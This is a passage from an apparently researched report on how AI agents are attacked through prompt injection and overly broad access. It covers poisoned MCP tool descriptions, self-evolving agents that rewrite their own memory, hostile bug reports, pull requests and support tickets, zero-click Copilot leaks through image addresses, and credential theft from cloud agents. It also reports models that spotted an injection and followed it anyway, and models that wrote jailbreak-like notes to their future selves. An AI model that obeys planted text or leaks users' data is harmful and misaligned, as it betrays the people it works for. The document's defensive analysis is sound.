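The July test also counted attacks with different degrees of harm as successes. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 12.1% delivered the planted secret to the researchers' server, and another 23% contacted the server without delivering it. In the rest, the agent made a call that served the attacker, but nothing reached the server. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the prompt injection but carried out the instruction anyway.

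Results were less reassuring in *When the Manual Lies* (2026), where eight older models usually completed both the user's request and the attacker's. In tests of leaking sensitive information, GPT-4o did both essentially every time, so no failed task would have made the user suspicious.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examined tools that web pages offer to agents, comparing two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Most of the misleading tool descriptions that had worked on the older models worked less often on the newer ones. But attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on average, and better model judgement may not prevent them.

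Attackers can also improve their wording automatically. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, *MCP-ITP* (2026) achieved an 84.2% success rate with automatically generated descriptions while avoiding detection. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### When a malicious tool is ordinary malware

Many MCP servers run as programs on the user's computer, so a malicious one may be able to read files and send them elsewhere without involving the model. A mail tool could also send the message the user asked for and secretly keep a copy. Both are ordinary malware, and a model that ignored every hostile instruction wouldn't stop them. Nor would it stop the harmful scripts in some of the malicious skills that researchers found in the wild.

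Microsoft made a related argument when it rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report about its agent framework, AutoGen. It said that an attacker "must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. The argument is strong when the server is a local program with all of the user's permissions, because the server's maker gains little from also manipulating the model.

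The argument is weaker for a server that runs on someone else's computer or inside a sandbox. That server can't open the user's files or mailbox itself, but a poisoned description can get the agent to open them for it. Connecting to a weather service shouldn't give its owner access to a user's email. A trusted maker may also sell a server or lose control of it after users have approved it.

### Agents designed to rewrite themselves

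Rehberger planted memories that ChatGPT's users hadn't asked for, but some agents rewrite their own memory and tools as part of their normal work. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call an agent self-evolving if a signal of success or failure guides its changes, the changes last beyond the session, and the agent decides for itself when and what to change. This definition excludes agents that merely save every conversation.

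The survey describes each round of change as θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ). The agent's current state, θₜ, consists of its model, memory, instructions, tools, and the structure that connects them. τₜ is what happened during the latest work, and rₜ is the feedback on how well it went. The function f turns these into the agent's next state, θₜ₊₁. In some designs f is part of θ, so the agent can also rewrite its own update procedure.

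Existing systems change different parts of themselves. Reflexion stores written criticisms of its own performance, Voyager writes and reuses small programs, and Gödel Agent rewrites the code that governs its behaviour.

An attacker can reach the agent through τ, because an agent that learns from its work also learns from the web pages and emails it reads while working. Text that affects one task may end up in a lasting note or a new tool, even if the text never mentions memory. If the change seems to help, the feedback gives the agent a reason to keep it. A program the agent wrote for itself also has no outside developer whose reputation or earlier versions anyone could check.

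Recovery is also harder for self-evolving agents. A developer can clear a one-off injection from an ordinary agent by restarting it, and can compare the agent's tools with the originals. A self-evolving agent may have built many later changes on top of the planted one. If it can also edit its own safety checks, those checks may no longer be reliable.

Lin and colleagues compared OpenClaw, which adds some self-evolution to an ordinary agent, with Hermes, which they describe as built around self-evolution. All 40 of their test attacks left lasting changes in Hermes, and its security scanner blocked only one. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a blocked attack shouldn't leave lasting changes, but the scanner was clearly of little use. The test measured whether changes lasted, not how much harm they would do. The survey also divides the possible points of attack into 25 categories. The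 researchers judge that 17 of these have no effective defence, though the field is new and this is not a measured failure rate.

An agent can write itself bad instructions without an attacker. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a problem that OpenAI disclosed in September. During training, some models had to summarise long tasks so they could continue after their working text was cleared. OpenAI found 27 summaries in one training run that resembled jailbreaks, and at least one of the false instructions affected what happened next.

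Checking a note's source would not have caught those summaries, because the model itself wrote them. Fingerprints are also less useful for self-evolving agents. An MCP description seldom needs to change, so a mismatch is a good reason to stop and ask the user. But a self-evolving agent is supposed to change its tools, and asking the user about every change would remove much of the autonomy it was built for.

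## Coding agents with access to every project

An attacker doesn't need to alter an agent's settings, memory or tools if the agent's login already gives it more access than the task requires. Coding agents are the simplest examples of this excessive data exposure, because developers often give an agent one login for many projects.

### A bug report on GitHub

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a public bug report could lead an agent to publish its user's private data. The demonstration, which the company describes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), used Claude Desktop and GitHub's official MCP server. The user's GitHub account had one public repository (a project's store of code), which contained a simple Pacman game, and several private ones.

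The researchers opened an issue on the public repository, which any GitHub user could do, and put instructions for an agent in it. The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the issue, opened the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

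Claude needed to read the issues in one public repository, but its login also let it read the private repositories and post publicly. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Nobody had tampered with the server or its tools, so OWASP's supply-chain label for this attack fits badly. Any agent that used the server was exposed, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* said the problem had "no obvious fix".

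One reader, losvedir, disagreed in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a discussion on Hacker News, pointing out that GitHub already offers tokens that work for a single repository. losvedir argued that anyone who gives an agent a credential should assume the agent can do whatever the credential permits. This is a good answer to the demonstration because, although GitHub can't stop a model from following a stranger's instructions, a token for the Pacman game alone would have left Claude with no private repositories to copy from.

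Invariant Labs argues that such tokens "often impose rigid constraints that limit an agent's functionality". It recommends software that limits an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped Claude when it tried to open a second. Invariant Labs sells software of this kind.

That August, GitHub added a different safeguard, a scan for secrets such as passwords and keys in MCP tool calls involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The scan can stop an agent from posting a stolen key, but it probably wouldn't have stopped this leak, because a salary or a plan to move abroad isn't a credential.

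### A pull request in Azure DevOps

Companies use Microsoft's Azure DevOps to store code, review changes and release software. In July 2026, Manifold Security demonstrated an attack through the service's official MCP server. Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the hostile text was in a pull request description. Azure DevOps hid the text from people reading the page but sent it to agents.

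When a developer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent followed the hidden instructions. It read a confidential page in another project's wiki and posted the contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), the agent also approved the attacker's change and started a software release in the other project. The attack worked with Claude Code and the command-line version of Copilot.

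The attacker needed access to one project, so a contractor or a colleague on another team could carry out this attack, but not just any stranger. The agent needed only the proposed change and the surrounding code for the review, but it had all of the reviewer's permissions, and reviewers are often senior developers with access to many projects. Azure DevOps let the agent open the wiki page because the reviewer had permission to open it, without checking whether the code review required it.

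Microsoft had already added spotlighting, a way of labelling outsiders' text, to the server. It covered wiki pages and the output of automated jobs, but not pull request descriptions. Labelling those descriptions too would not change what an agent could access if it obeyed hidden text.

Microsoft acknowledged the report but had not released a fix or assigned a CVE when Manifold published its findings on 21 July. Two weeks later, Microsoft made a hosted version of the server generally available. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) doesn't mention the flaw, so it is unclear whether the company has fixed it.

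### A support ticket in a Supabase database

Supabase provides databases for app developers. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to one of these databases through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025) describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by a customer, contains instructions to copy a private table of access tokens into the ticket's messages. The agent copies the tokens, and the customer can then read them.

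The agent needed to read only the tickets. Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that determine which records each account may see. The agent's account was exempt from those rules, so it could read every table and write to the messages.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security, but accepts that the server in this case had higher privileges. The distinction makes little difference to a victim, since the database enforced its rules on customers but not on the agent. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

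Supabase had tried adding warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and had experimented with models that detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of an app's users. The advice's author admits that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database, so it may not help the people who most need it.

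Supabase can also restrict an agent to one project, but that would not have stopped this attack if the tickets and tokens were in the same project. The agent needed a login limited to the ticket table. Read-only mode would have prevented it from writing the tokens into the ticket. Willison notes that this mode removes one part of the lethal trifecta, but he still considers a read-only connection enormously risky. The agent can still read the tokens and may have another tool that can send them out.

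### One project out of forty

An invented example shows how different limits affect an attacker. A developer has 40 projects, 39 of them private, and asks an agent to fix a bug in the public one. A stranger has planted instructions in a bug report there, and the agent obeys them. The table compares four tokens the developer might have given it:

| Token | Private projects the agent can read | Can it post on the public project? | Can it submit the fix? |
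|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write, all 40 projects | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only, all 40 projects | 39 | No | No |
| Read all 40, write only to the public one | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Read and write, public project only | 0 | Yes | Yes |

With the read-only token, the agent can read all 39 private projects but can't publish anything through the code-hosting site. If it has tools to send email or open web addresses, it could still leak the projects' contents in an email or in the address itself. The developer also has to submit the fix by hand, and may be tempted to go back to the broader token to avoid this.

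Restricting only where the agent can write protects the private projects from damage, but the agent can still leak their contents because the one place it can write is public.

With a token for one project, the agent can still post anything in public, but it can't read the other 39 projects and so can't leak their contents. The attacker can still damage the public project, for example by having the agent add faulty code. The token also helps only if the agent can't find another credential, and coding agents often run on computers that hold several. A GitHub researcher got Copilot to leak an access token stored on the developer's machine.

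A narrow token also protects against repeated attempts. Suppose the agent obeys only one hostile bug report in 50, and the attacker files 50. If the agent reads them all and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. One success could expose all 39 private projects if the agent's token covers all 40 projects, but a token for only the public project can't be used to read the private ones, however many attempts succeed.

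### Why agents have broad access

Some services make a broad token the easy choice. In Azure DevOps, a user can create a single token for "All accessible organizations", which may cover several companies' projects. Microsoft's *Retirement of Global Personal Access Tokens in Azure DevOps* (2025) says these tokens are convenient but concentrate risk in one credential. Microsoft planned to block new ones in March 2026, then dropped that step. It also postponed the shutdown of existing ones from 1 December 2026 to 27 January 2027. One developer replied to the announcement that publishing an extension seemed to require such a token, and asked what would replace it.

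In other cases, developers had no way to restrict an agent's access narrowly enough. In September 2025, Supabase was still planning tokens that could limit an agent to particular tools and data. Its current guide tells developers who connect agents to automated jobs to create a token with only "the necessary scopes".

Setup defaults matter too, because many people never change them. According to its installation page, Supabase's server gives an agent access to every project in the organisation unless the developer names a specific project. The agent can also write to databases unless the developer turns on read-only mode. Supabase recommends both restrictions and fills them in when a developer copies the address from its dashboard, but the basic example on the installation page has neither. Of the server's eight groups of tools, only the storage tools are off by default, and the stated reason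 is to keep the list of tools short.

An agent can also have too many tools. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's server offered more than 90, some of them high-risk, and their descriptions took up over 46,000 tokens of the model's context. Most programs that connect to MCP servers gave users no easy way to choose a safe subset. If an update added a tool for deleting repositories, most agents would get it automatically. Removing tools helps, but it doesn't replace a narrow access token, because an agent whose only tool reads files can still read them in all 40 projects if its token allows it.

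Access also builds up over time. A developer who uses one agent for months must either give it a token that covers every likely task or keep issuing new ones. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep them when those features are removed. *MAP* (2026) points out that several services may share one database account. A reporting agent that only needs to read sales figures may then be able to change them, because another program on the same account needs write access.

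### Measurements of MCP servers' access

The available figures show more about what MCP servers can do than about what agents need. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications in 23 categories and found that 1,438 (56%) used network functions and 1,237 (48%) used system resources. Less popular applications often contained a disproportionate share of high-risk operations.

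These numbers show that powerful access is common, but they don't measure how much of it is excessive. A weather tool, for example, has to use the network. The study also examined code rather than the tokens that people gave to running agents, so it can't show how many developers are in the same position as the one with 40 projects.

Measuring excess access requires comparing the access a program has with the access it uses. *MAP* does this for database servers by checking whether the setup instructions ask for a more powerful login than the operations in the code require. This check would still miss some of the danger in the Supabase case, because a server that can run any query has a use for a powerful login even when a particular request, such as listing support tickets, does not need one.

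Excessive permissions are also common in ordinary cloud software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which run on a cloud company's computers only when something calls them, and found that 376 (47.7%) had more permissions than they needed. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, about 284 times the 1,896 that were necessary.

That ratio exaggerates how careless the typical developer was. Many had used wildcards, single entries that grant a whole family of permissions, and the study counted every permission in the family. But wildcards also help explain the excess access, since they save a developer from working out which permissions a program needs. These applications were not agents, so the 47.7% figure can't be applied to agents directly. It does show that developers grant too much access even to programs whose code determines what they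 will do. An agent's needs are harder to predict, which gives developers more reason to grant extra access.

### The cost of narrow access

The main argument against narrow tokens is that they make agents less useful. A bug in one project may come from a library in another, and the developer may not know that until the agent has investigated. An agent with access to only one project would have to stop and ask for access to the other. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session has the same drawback, because it would block a legitimate fix that involved both repositories.

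Frequent approval requests can also weaken security. Supabase recommends that users approve each tool call by hand, but warns that they will get tired of doing so. Someone who has approved thirty requests in an afternoon may not read the next one. If narrow tokens led to many more prompts, users might choose "Always Allow" or create one token with access to everything.

This is a real drawback, but it is a stronger argument against approving every action than against narrow tokens. A developer chooses a token before the agent has read anything hostile, and the restriction then holds without further attention. In the example with 40 projects, an agent that needed a library would make one extra request, to read one named project. That request is easier to judge than a long series of tool calls, and approving it would expose one private project instead of 39. The developer should still check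 whether the task requires that project, for example if an agent fixing a bug in a public game asks to read the payroll project.

The argument for broad access is stronger for agents whose work doesn't divide naturally into projects. Code is already split into projects, and a bug report usually belongs to one of them. An office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot is useful largely because it can search across a person's email, files and meetings, so users can't narrow its access as easily without losing much of its usefulness.

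## An office assistant that leaked files after one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their own email, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract this material by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. EchoLeak demonstrated excessive data exposure through indirect prompt injection, and no one is known to have used it against a real victim.

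### How the email reached the model

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches for relevant material and adds it to the question in the text the model reads, because the model wasn't trained on the company's documents. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal company websites and chat history.

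Suppose an employee asks when a new product will launch. The search might return a confidential launch plan, a chat with a colleague and an email from a supplier. The model may need all three to give a good answer, but someone outside the company wrote the email.

The details of Copilot's search aren't public. For illustration, Ravia assumes a common method in which software turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then compares the question's vector, q, with each document's vector, d:

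similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Who wrote the document doesn't affect the result, so a stranger's email can rank above a colleague's memo if it seems closer to the question. An attacker can't know what the employee will ask, so Aim Labs wrote a long email relevant to many routine workplace questions.

EchoLeak is known as a "zero-click" attack, but the victim has to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning email in the background. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives a more precise account, in which the attack starts when the employee asks a question and the search retrieves the email. The instructions in the email then lead Copilot to include in its answer the most sensitive information from its context, which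 can contain earlier messages in the conversation as well as the retrieved documents.

### How an answer can send data out

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, and the attacker, who had no account, couldn't read its answers. But an answer can leak data in the web address of a link or image, much as ChatGPT's macOS app leaked messages through invisible images.

A link works only if the employee clicks it, but the browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears. The employee may see only a broken image. These automatic requests gave Copilot the outside channel that completed the lethal trifecta.

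Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* traces the method to attacks on Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and fix the flaw, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and other assistants later fixed similar ones. By the time Aim Labs tested Copilot, Microsoft had several defences in place.

### Three defences that failed together

The main defences acted at different points between the email's arrival and the display of the answer:

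| Defence | Purpose | What it did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Detect hostile instructions and keep them away from the model | Whether an email that seemed harmless could still control the answer |
| Link removal | Remove links to outside websites from the answer | Whether an outsider's text had influenced the answer |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved sites | Whether an approved site would pass the request to another server |

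Copilot also normally cites the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee, but the researchers got it not to cite the hostile email.

Three defences offer much less protection if an attacker can test each one separately. Suppose each stops 90% of attempts, independently of the others. Only one random attempt in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three. But an attacker who tests them separately needs ten tries on average to find a way past each one, or about 30 in total, and can then combine the results in a single email.

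Aim Labs worked through Copilot's defences one at a time. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Reddy and Gujral write that the defences failed under "modest adversarial pressure", which understates that work, though three months is not long for an attacker who wants a large company's secrets.

Injections were also especially hard for the classifier to detect. Ravia points out that an injection can be about any topic and in any language or tone, while good collections of real attacks to train a classifier on are scarce. The other two defences dealt with the answer after the email had influenced it. None of the three enforced a rule that text from outside the company must not determine which internal data goes into an answer.

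### Testing the term "LLM scope violation"

Ravia calls this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia argues that naming a type of attack can help engineers design a specific defence against it, as happened with stack overflows, a type of memory error in ordinary software.

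Despite the name, EchoLeak involved no violation in the ordinary sense of a login's scope, because Copilot was authorised to read everything it retrieved. Copilot's access system limits each employee to their own data, which can still include sensitive material, as heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes. Goldman explains the name as a model being tricked into accessing or exposing data beyond what it is "authorized or intended to handle".

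Access control worked as designed, since the employee was allowed to read the document. The flaws were that an outsider's email could influence what Copilot did with the document, and that the result could get out. Without a way out, the email could still have distorted Copilot's answer, but the attacker would have received nothing.

Tighter permissions would have limited the loss without stopping the attack, and an office assistant needs broad access to be useful.

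Willison (2025) objects that EchoLeak isn't a new pattern and doesn't need a new term, since prompt injection has always worked because models can't take account of where text came from. He is right about the cause, and Ravia's definition also fits the earlier attack in which a public bug report led Claude to publish data from private GitHub projects.

The term is more useful as a description of what a defence should prevent. Software could record where each text came from and stop outsiders' text from controlling how internal data is used, which is the idea behind information-flow rules. But it can be hard to tell what the user has consented to. Suppose a supplier emails about an unpaid invoice, and an employee tells Copilot to draft a reply. The supplier's email then determines which internal records Copilot looks up, as the hostile email did in EchoLeak, but here the employee wants that.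 If the email also asks about other suppliers' prices, the employee's request doesn't make clear whether Copilot should look those up too.

### The fix and the severity score

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral say the full fix also came in May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

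Gruss told Goldman that the time Microsoft took was "on the (very) high side", partly because the right teams had to learn about a new kind of flaw. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, customers could not have prevented the attack in the meantime by changing administrator settings or user behaviour.

Microsoft said no customers were affected. It runs the service and was in the best position to look for attacks, although outsiders can't check its logs. The public record, GCVE (2025), also shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation three days after publication. The fix came before publication, so criminals who learned of EchoLeak from the announcement were too late to use it.

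The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is slightly misleading because the attack was a demonstration on a real product. They also describe earlier prompt injection attacks as largely theoretical, even though researchers had already extracted data from ChatGPT and other products. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the assistant to a hostile source or greatly limited what an attacker could take.

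Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores reflect an attack that was easy to carry out over a network, needed no action by the user and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the harm crossed a security boundary and that an attacker could alter some data, but the US database's score includes neither factor.

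### SearchLeak

In *SearchLeak* (June 2026), the security company Varonis demonstrated another attack on Copilot, this time on the search feature in its enterprise version. An employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft website, and the link contains a request that Copilot carries out without the employee typing anything. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox and puts the title of an email into the address of an image, which sends the title to the attacker.

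Copilot used the employee's logged-in session and its normal permission to search company data. Three checks were missing or came too late:

- The search page did not ask the employee to confirm a request that came from a link.
- Copilot made the answer safe to display only after finishing it, but the browser was already loading content from the unfinished answer.
- The content security policy approved Bing, Microsoft's search engine, without preventing Bing from passing the data to an outside server.

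In Varonis's example, the email's title contained a security code, so the leak could also lead to authentication hijacking. Varonis says the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access" to the organisation's data. This fairly describes what Copilot could search, but the attacker doesn't get a Microsoft 365 login and receives only the data that Copilot finds and sends out in each attack.

SearchLeak resembles the flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Builder, because the attacker's text reaches the model as the user's own request. Separating emails from internal documents wouldn't have stopped it. It also fits Ravia's term "scope violation" less well, because the link came from an untrusted source but the request reached Copilot in the same form as an employee's search of their own mailbox. A defence against scope violations would have to record the source of the request as well as the source of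 each document.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, lists SearchLeak as CVE-2026-42824. It classes the flaw as critical but scores it only 6.5. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, knew of no exploitation and required no action from customers.

The need for a click explains only part of the gap between EchoLeak's score of 9.3 and SearchLeak's 6.5. If EchoLeak had also needed a click, Microsoft's assessment would have given it 8.2 under the standard formula. The rest of the gap arises because Microsoft didn't count SearchLeak as crossing a security boundary or altering data. The US database had made the same two judgements about EchoLeak and scored it 7.5. On that basis, the attacks are one point apart, and the click accounts for the whole difference.

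### What the first fix left open

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through a Microsoft service that the content security policy had approved. Aim Labs used one connected with Teams, Microsoft's chat program, and Varonis used Bing. Bing was on the full list of approved sites that Ravia's report had included in 2025. Microsoft seems to have closed the route that Aim Labs found without closing similar routes through other approved services. SearchLeak doesn't show that the fix failed against the original attack, since the hostile text arrived in a different way.

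In October 2025, between those two attacks, Rehberger reported another in which the hostile text was in a shared Word document. In the demonstration, the user only had to type a greeting to Copilot, which then found an email and leaked its contents through a request for a web font. Microsoft finished fixing the problem in March 2026.

Rehberger found that the list of approved sites varied with the program Copilot was running in. Some lists included test systems, and a few entries contained what looked like employees' usernames. Embrace The Red concludes that these lists are not a reliable security boundary for Copilot. It also argues that outside communication is the only part of the lethal trifecta that Microsoft can realistically control, since Copilot has to read both private data and other people's messages. A strict limit on where data can go would still help, but a long list of approved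 services isn't strict if some of them forward requests elsewhere.

The strongest evidence came on 3 December 2026, when the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. The attacker again sent an email that Copilot retrieved when the employee made an ordinary request. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. These were research demonstrations, and Cato knew of no real attacks, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to hackers.

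| Attack | Source of the hostile text | What the user did | How data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image, through a Teams service | May 2025 |
| Rehberger's attack | Shared document | Typed a message to Copilot | Web font | March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link | Clicked once | Image, through Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak | Email | Made an ordinary request | Image, file link or code | September to November 2026 |

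Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the attack's image route also went through Bing. Microsoft fixed it at least three months after announcing the SearchLeak fix, which apparently hadn't closed every route through Bing. ReLeak shows that an outsider's email could still enter Copilot's context and control an answer more than a year after the EchoLeak fix.

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed its defences against indirect injection, which included "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". This blocking doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it can reliably stop a known method. But it doesn't stop methods Microsoft hasn't identified, and researchers kept finding new ones.

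Researchers reported other problems in the same product family. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot data leak with a severity of 9.3, but its brief description doesn't explain the attack. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) demonstrated that a malicious document could let an attacker send prompts to Copilot and read its replies during a victim's session.

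In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the ReLeak researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Researchers also examine Copilot closely because so many companies use it, which partly explains the number of flaws they find. But repeated leaks through similar routes are good evidence that Microsoft blocked individual attacks more successfully than it fixed their shared cause.

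### Keeping outside email out of internal answers

Reddy and Gujral propose sorting Copilot's sources into levels of trust and using only one level for each answer. Copilot would use internal sources by default and include outside email only when the employee asked for it. They argue that EchoLeak would then fail because a stranger's email would never appear beside the confidential documents.

This would make Copilot less useful. If an employee asked whether the price a customer accepted by email matched the contract, Copilot would need both outside and internal material to answer. The risk would return if the employee allowed Copilot to combine them. Sorting by sender also isn't completely reliable, since an attacker might take over a colleague's account, or a colleague might paste hostile text into an internal document without noticing.

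Reddy and Gujral also compare how well different defences would work. They expect separating sources to prevent scope violations but not zero-click leaks, and strict limits on outside content to prevent zero-click leaks but not scope violations. The first expectation is hard to reconcile with their argument that separating sources would make EchoLeak fail. They also refer to "our tests" when discussing the comparison, but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. The comparison is therefore only a theoretical argument for combining the defences.

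Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Copilot could do this, for example, by displaying answers without anything that the browser loads automatically from another server. Employees would lose some images and formatting, but they could still ask questions about email and internal files. The change would have blocked the automatic image and font requests in all four attacks, though not necessarily ReLeak's routes through a file link or code.

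## One cloud agent that could reach all the others

The attacks on Copilot exposed what one employee could read. On 8 October 2026 Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, a research demonstration in which one agent's login gave access to every agent in the same cloud account and region. The agents ran on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for building and running agents, including public ones such as customer-support chatbots.

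The demonstration combined all three threats. The researchers took an agent's credentials, used them to read private conversations and source code, and rewrote other agents' memories. They got in by direct prompt injection, typing a request in a chat with the agent. An attacker can gain access this way through a company's public agent, which often has more access than the people chatting with it.

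### Cloud roles and temporary credentials

A program that runs in the cloud often needs access to other things there, such as a folder of product manuals. AWS can grant this access through a role, which is a named list of permissions that a program can take on while it runs. AWS issues the program temporary credentials for the role, and these expire within hours. If the program's owner stored a password in it instead, anyone who copied the program would also have the password.

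The program gets its credentials from a metadata service that it can reach from inside the machine it runs on. In AgentCore, that machine is a microVM, a small virtual computer that AWS creates for one user's session and destroys afterwards. The metadata service doesn't check who is requesting the credentials or why. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can get them.

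This works well for a program that does only what its owner wrote, but an agent also takes requests from outsiders. A customer can't contact the metadata service, but an agent with a web tool can contact it for them, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Attackers have long used ordinary web servers this way, getting them to fetch addresses that only the servers can reach. In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) considers only the first step of Zenity's attack new, because a sentence in a chat was enough to trigger it.

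### From a chat message to every agent

Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. They asked it to fetch its own credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack also worked through a tool for running commands. The agent was allowed to make web requests, and nothing checked whether the person chatting with it was entitled to use the agent's role.

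After that, the researchers no longer needed the agent. They loaded the credentials on their own computer and used AWS's services directly, according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026). A single prompt was enough to steal the credentials, but the rest of the attack was ordinary use of AWS with a valid login. A more careful model might have refused the first request, but it could not have stopped anything after the theft.

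The researchers' access then depended on the role, and AgentCore's default role covered all the AgentCore resources in the region, not just those of its own agent. The researchers found the other agents through the names of their logs and downloaded the software packages those agents ran from. The packages contained source code and could also contain passwords or keys that a developer had left there. The role also let the researchers send requests to internal agents that were not meant to be public.

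The researchers could also retrieve keys for outside services. For example, if an internal agent used a customer database run by another company, an attacker might be able to log in to it without going through AWS again.

### The default role and a role for one agent

A role limited to the public agent would not have prevented the theft of its credentials, but it would have made them much less valuable. The table compares the access that Cornelißen describes with the most that such a limited role would allow:

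| What the attacker wants | Default role | Role limited to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| A list of agents | All in the region | None of the others |
| Private conversations | Those of every agent | Those of the public agent |
| Source code | That of every agent | That of the public agent |
| Use of internal agents | Yes | No |
| Changes to long-term memory | Any agent's | The public agent's |
| Keys for outside services | Those of other agents too | Those the public agent uses |

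The default role made every agent about as easy to attack as the weakest one. Suppose a company runs 20 agents, including one for payroll, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of stealing each one's credentials. If each agent has its own role, the risk to the payroll agent is 2%. Under the default role, a successful attack on any of the 20 also exposes the payroll agent, so its risk rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

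Even a role used by only one agent can be too broad. If a support agent keeps notes on thousands of customers and its role gives access to all the notes, one customer who steals the credentials can read everyone else's. AWS says companies can't narrow an agent's role for each request through AgentCore's settings. The agent's software can get temporary credentials with fewer permissions, which limits the tools that use them. But the full role's credentials would still be available from the metadata service.

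Separate roles only isolate agents if the agents also run on separate machines. AgentCore can run several agents on one machine in a customer's own account, but AWS warns that any code on that machine can read every agent's credentials. An attacker who fools any one of the agents could then get the role with the most access.

### Why altered memory outlasts expired credentials

Zenity's researchers added entries to other agents' long-term memory so that each agent would open a web address before every answer and follow the instructions there. An attacker who controlled that address could keep changing the instructions after the stolen credentials expired. According to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), the altered agents kept forwarding users' conversations to the attacker.

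The memory lasts because AgentCore stores it outside the microVM. When a session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and anything an attacker left on it, but the next session loads the same memory. Cancelling the credentials or narrowing the role would prevent new changes to the memory, but somebody would still have to find and delete the false entries already there. That may be difficult because the default role also let an attacker delete records of past conversations.

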